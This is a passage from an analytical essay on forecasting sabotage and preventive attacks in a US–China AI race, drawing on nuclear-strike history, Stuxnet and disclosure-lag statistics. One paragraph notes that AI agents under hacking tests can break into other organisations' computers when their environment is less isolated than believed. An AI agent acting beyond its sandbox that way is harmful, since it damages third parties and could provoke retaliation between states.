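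Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do either if the two sides had fought before, if the state building the programme was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold attackers back.

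In the earlier model, the hazard of preventive attack is ρ × F(L), the rate of occasions to decide times the chance of attacking on each. A list of attacks alone gives only the product. To estimate the two factors separately, we also need the cases in which a government considered an attack but did not carry it out. Suppose governments seriously considered an attack 20 times in 60 years and went ahead 5 times. Then an occasion arose every three years on average, and the chance of attacking on each was 25%. Real archives would miss some occasions, especially in closed regimes, so the estimated rate would be too low and the estimated chance too high.

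The estimates are imprecise. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of attempts to repeat published research, reports that rerunning the original data and code reproduced the 2010 article's coefficient for past violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. This confirms the arithmetic but does not test the result against new data or other assumptions. The 95% interval runs from 0.87 to 4.82. In a logistic model, a coefficient in that range would multiply the odds of an attack by between 2.4 and about 120.

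Two of the three risk factors apply to both sides of an AI race between the United States and China. Their troops fought each other in Korea, and their governments' interests clearly differ. Only China is highly autocratic, so the nuclear precedent suggests that an American attack on a Chinese project is more likely than the reverse. This fits Jacob Stokes's proposal better than the usual MAIM scenario, in which China sabotages a leading American project.

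The finding about retaliation is the least safe to apply to the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's count covers targets without them, and a state that bombed those targets could expect to survive any response. The count therefore can't be used to estimate how strongly the fear of nuclear retaliation would affect an attacker. The record also provides little evidence about the size of the lead. Its strongest factors describe how hostile the two states are, whereas Bas and Coe's model emphasised how soon the rival would finish. A forecaster can make the perceived loss depend on both hostility and the expected finish date, but would have to guess their relative weights.

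Covert attacks on nuclear programmes are probably more common than air strikes. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* reports that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national programmes. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which cheap, deniable attacks become worthwhile long before missile strikes do. A model calibrated only on air strikes would therefore underestimate the total hazard of disruption.

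Air strikes on nuclear facilities also provide some evidence about setbacks. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an International Security policy brief, argues that such strikes do not always achieve what their supporters claim. They may halt a programme temporarily, but the target may then move its work underground and try harder, while the attacker gains a false sense of security.

An attack can even make a programme finish sooner. Suppose a programme is four years from its goal and a strike destroys one year's progress. If the government then works 50% faster, it finishes the remaining five years' work in three years and four months, eight months earlier than without the strike. A simulation of attacks on AI projects should therefore let the target's speed change after a setback, and should allow for more secrecy. Governments might find it harder to hide a large data centre than a workshop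 full of centrifuges, so the nuclear record could overstate the increase in secrecy.

### Cyberattacks, accidents and late disclosure

Cyberattacks are so numerous that researchers can fit detailed Hawkes models to them, but the attacks often cluster for reasons other than retaliation. In the two-phase model of software vulnerabilities mentioned earlier, news of a flaw can start a wave of attacks. Suppose criminals use one newly published flaw against 100 companies in a week. A Hawkes model fitted to these attacks would have a high branching ratio and a lag of hours or days, even though none of the victims struck back. The estimate is therefore not evidence about retaliation between rival states. It is more useful for estimating how many AI companies a single flaw in shared software could affect at once.

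State cyber sabotage is much rarer, and it can stay hidden for a long time. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010, and no government has officially admitted to launching it. Security researchers identified it only in June 2010, and later found a version from 2007 or earlier. A record based on news reports would date the whole operation to 2010 and make the earlier years look safe.

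AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also break into other organisations' computers by accident. This can happen when a company tests their hacking skills in an environment that is less isolated than it believes. A forecaster should leave such incidents out when estimating the hazard of sabotage, because no government chose to cause them and fear of a rival's lead did not trigger them.

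The accidents belong in the model as possible triggers of a disruption. A victim may not know at first whether a foreign intelligence service or a badly supervised AI test caused a break-in. Suppose AI agents cause five such break-ins a year, and a government mistakes 2% of them for an enemy attack and retaliates. This adds 0.1 disruptions a year to the background rate, or one every ten years on average, even if no government plans a first strike. The rate would rise as companies run more agents and fall as intrusions become easier to trace.

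A record of accidents also depends on when companies find and disclose them. In the next table, which uses invented dates, one company discloses an accident in October, and three others then search their old logs and find accidents of their own.

| Company | Accident happened | Company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 January | 9 October |
| B | 2 April | 12 October |
| C | 19 June | 15 October |
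| D | 3 September | 2 October |

The accidents happened about 11 weeks apart, with no sign of clustering, but all of them were disclosed within a fortnight. If accidents happened independently at a rate of four a year, the chance of four or more in a given fortnight would be about 1 in 50,000. A forecaster who used the disclosure dates would therefore be almost certain that the accidents made one another more likely. Company D's accident would even seem to have triggered company A's, which happened almost eight months earlier. In this example only the disclosures are self-exciting, because each one gives other companies a reason to look for accidents of their own.

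Changes in reporting can mislead in the same way over longer periods. Browning and colleagues chose a period that ended before 2016 partly because ACLED greatly increased its capacity and updated its reporting methods that year. New laws that require AI companies to report incidents would have a similar effect. The number of known incidents could double while the true hazard stayed the same.

A forecaster needs to know both when each event happened and when it was discovered. The date it happened is the right one for estimating how often sabotage or accidents occur. The date of discovery matters for retaliation, because a government cannot respond to an attack it has not noticed. If a victim takes nine months to find an intrusion and two more to respond, a model that starts the kernel at the intrusion would estimate a lag of eleven months instead of two. It would also misjudge when the risk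 of retaliation is highest, since that risk is almost zero until discovery and then rises sharply.
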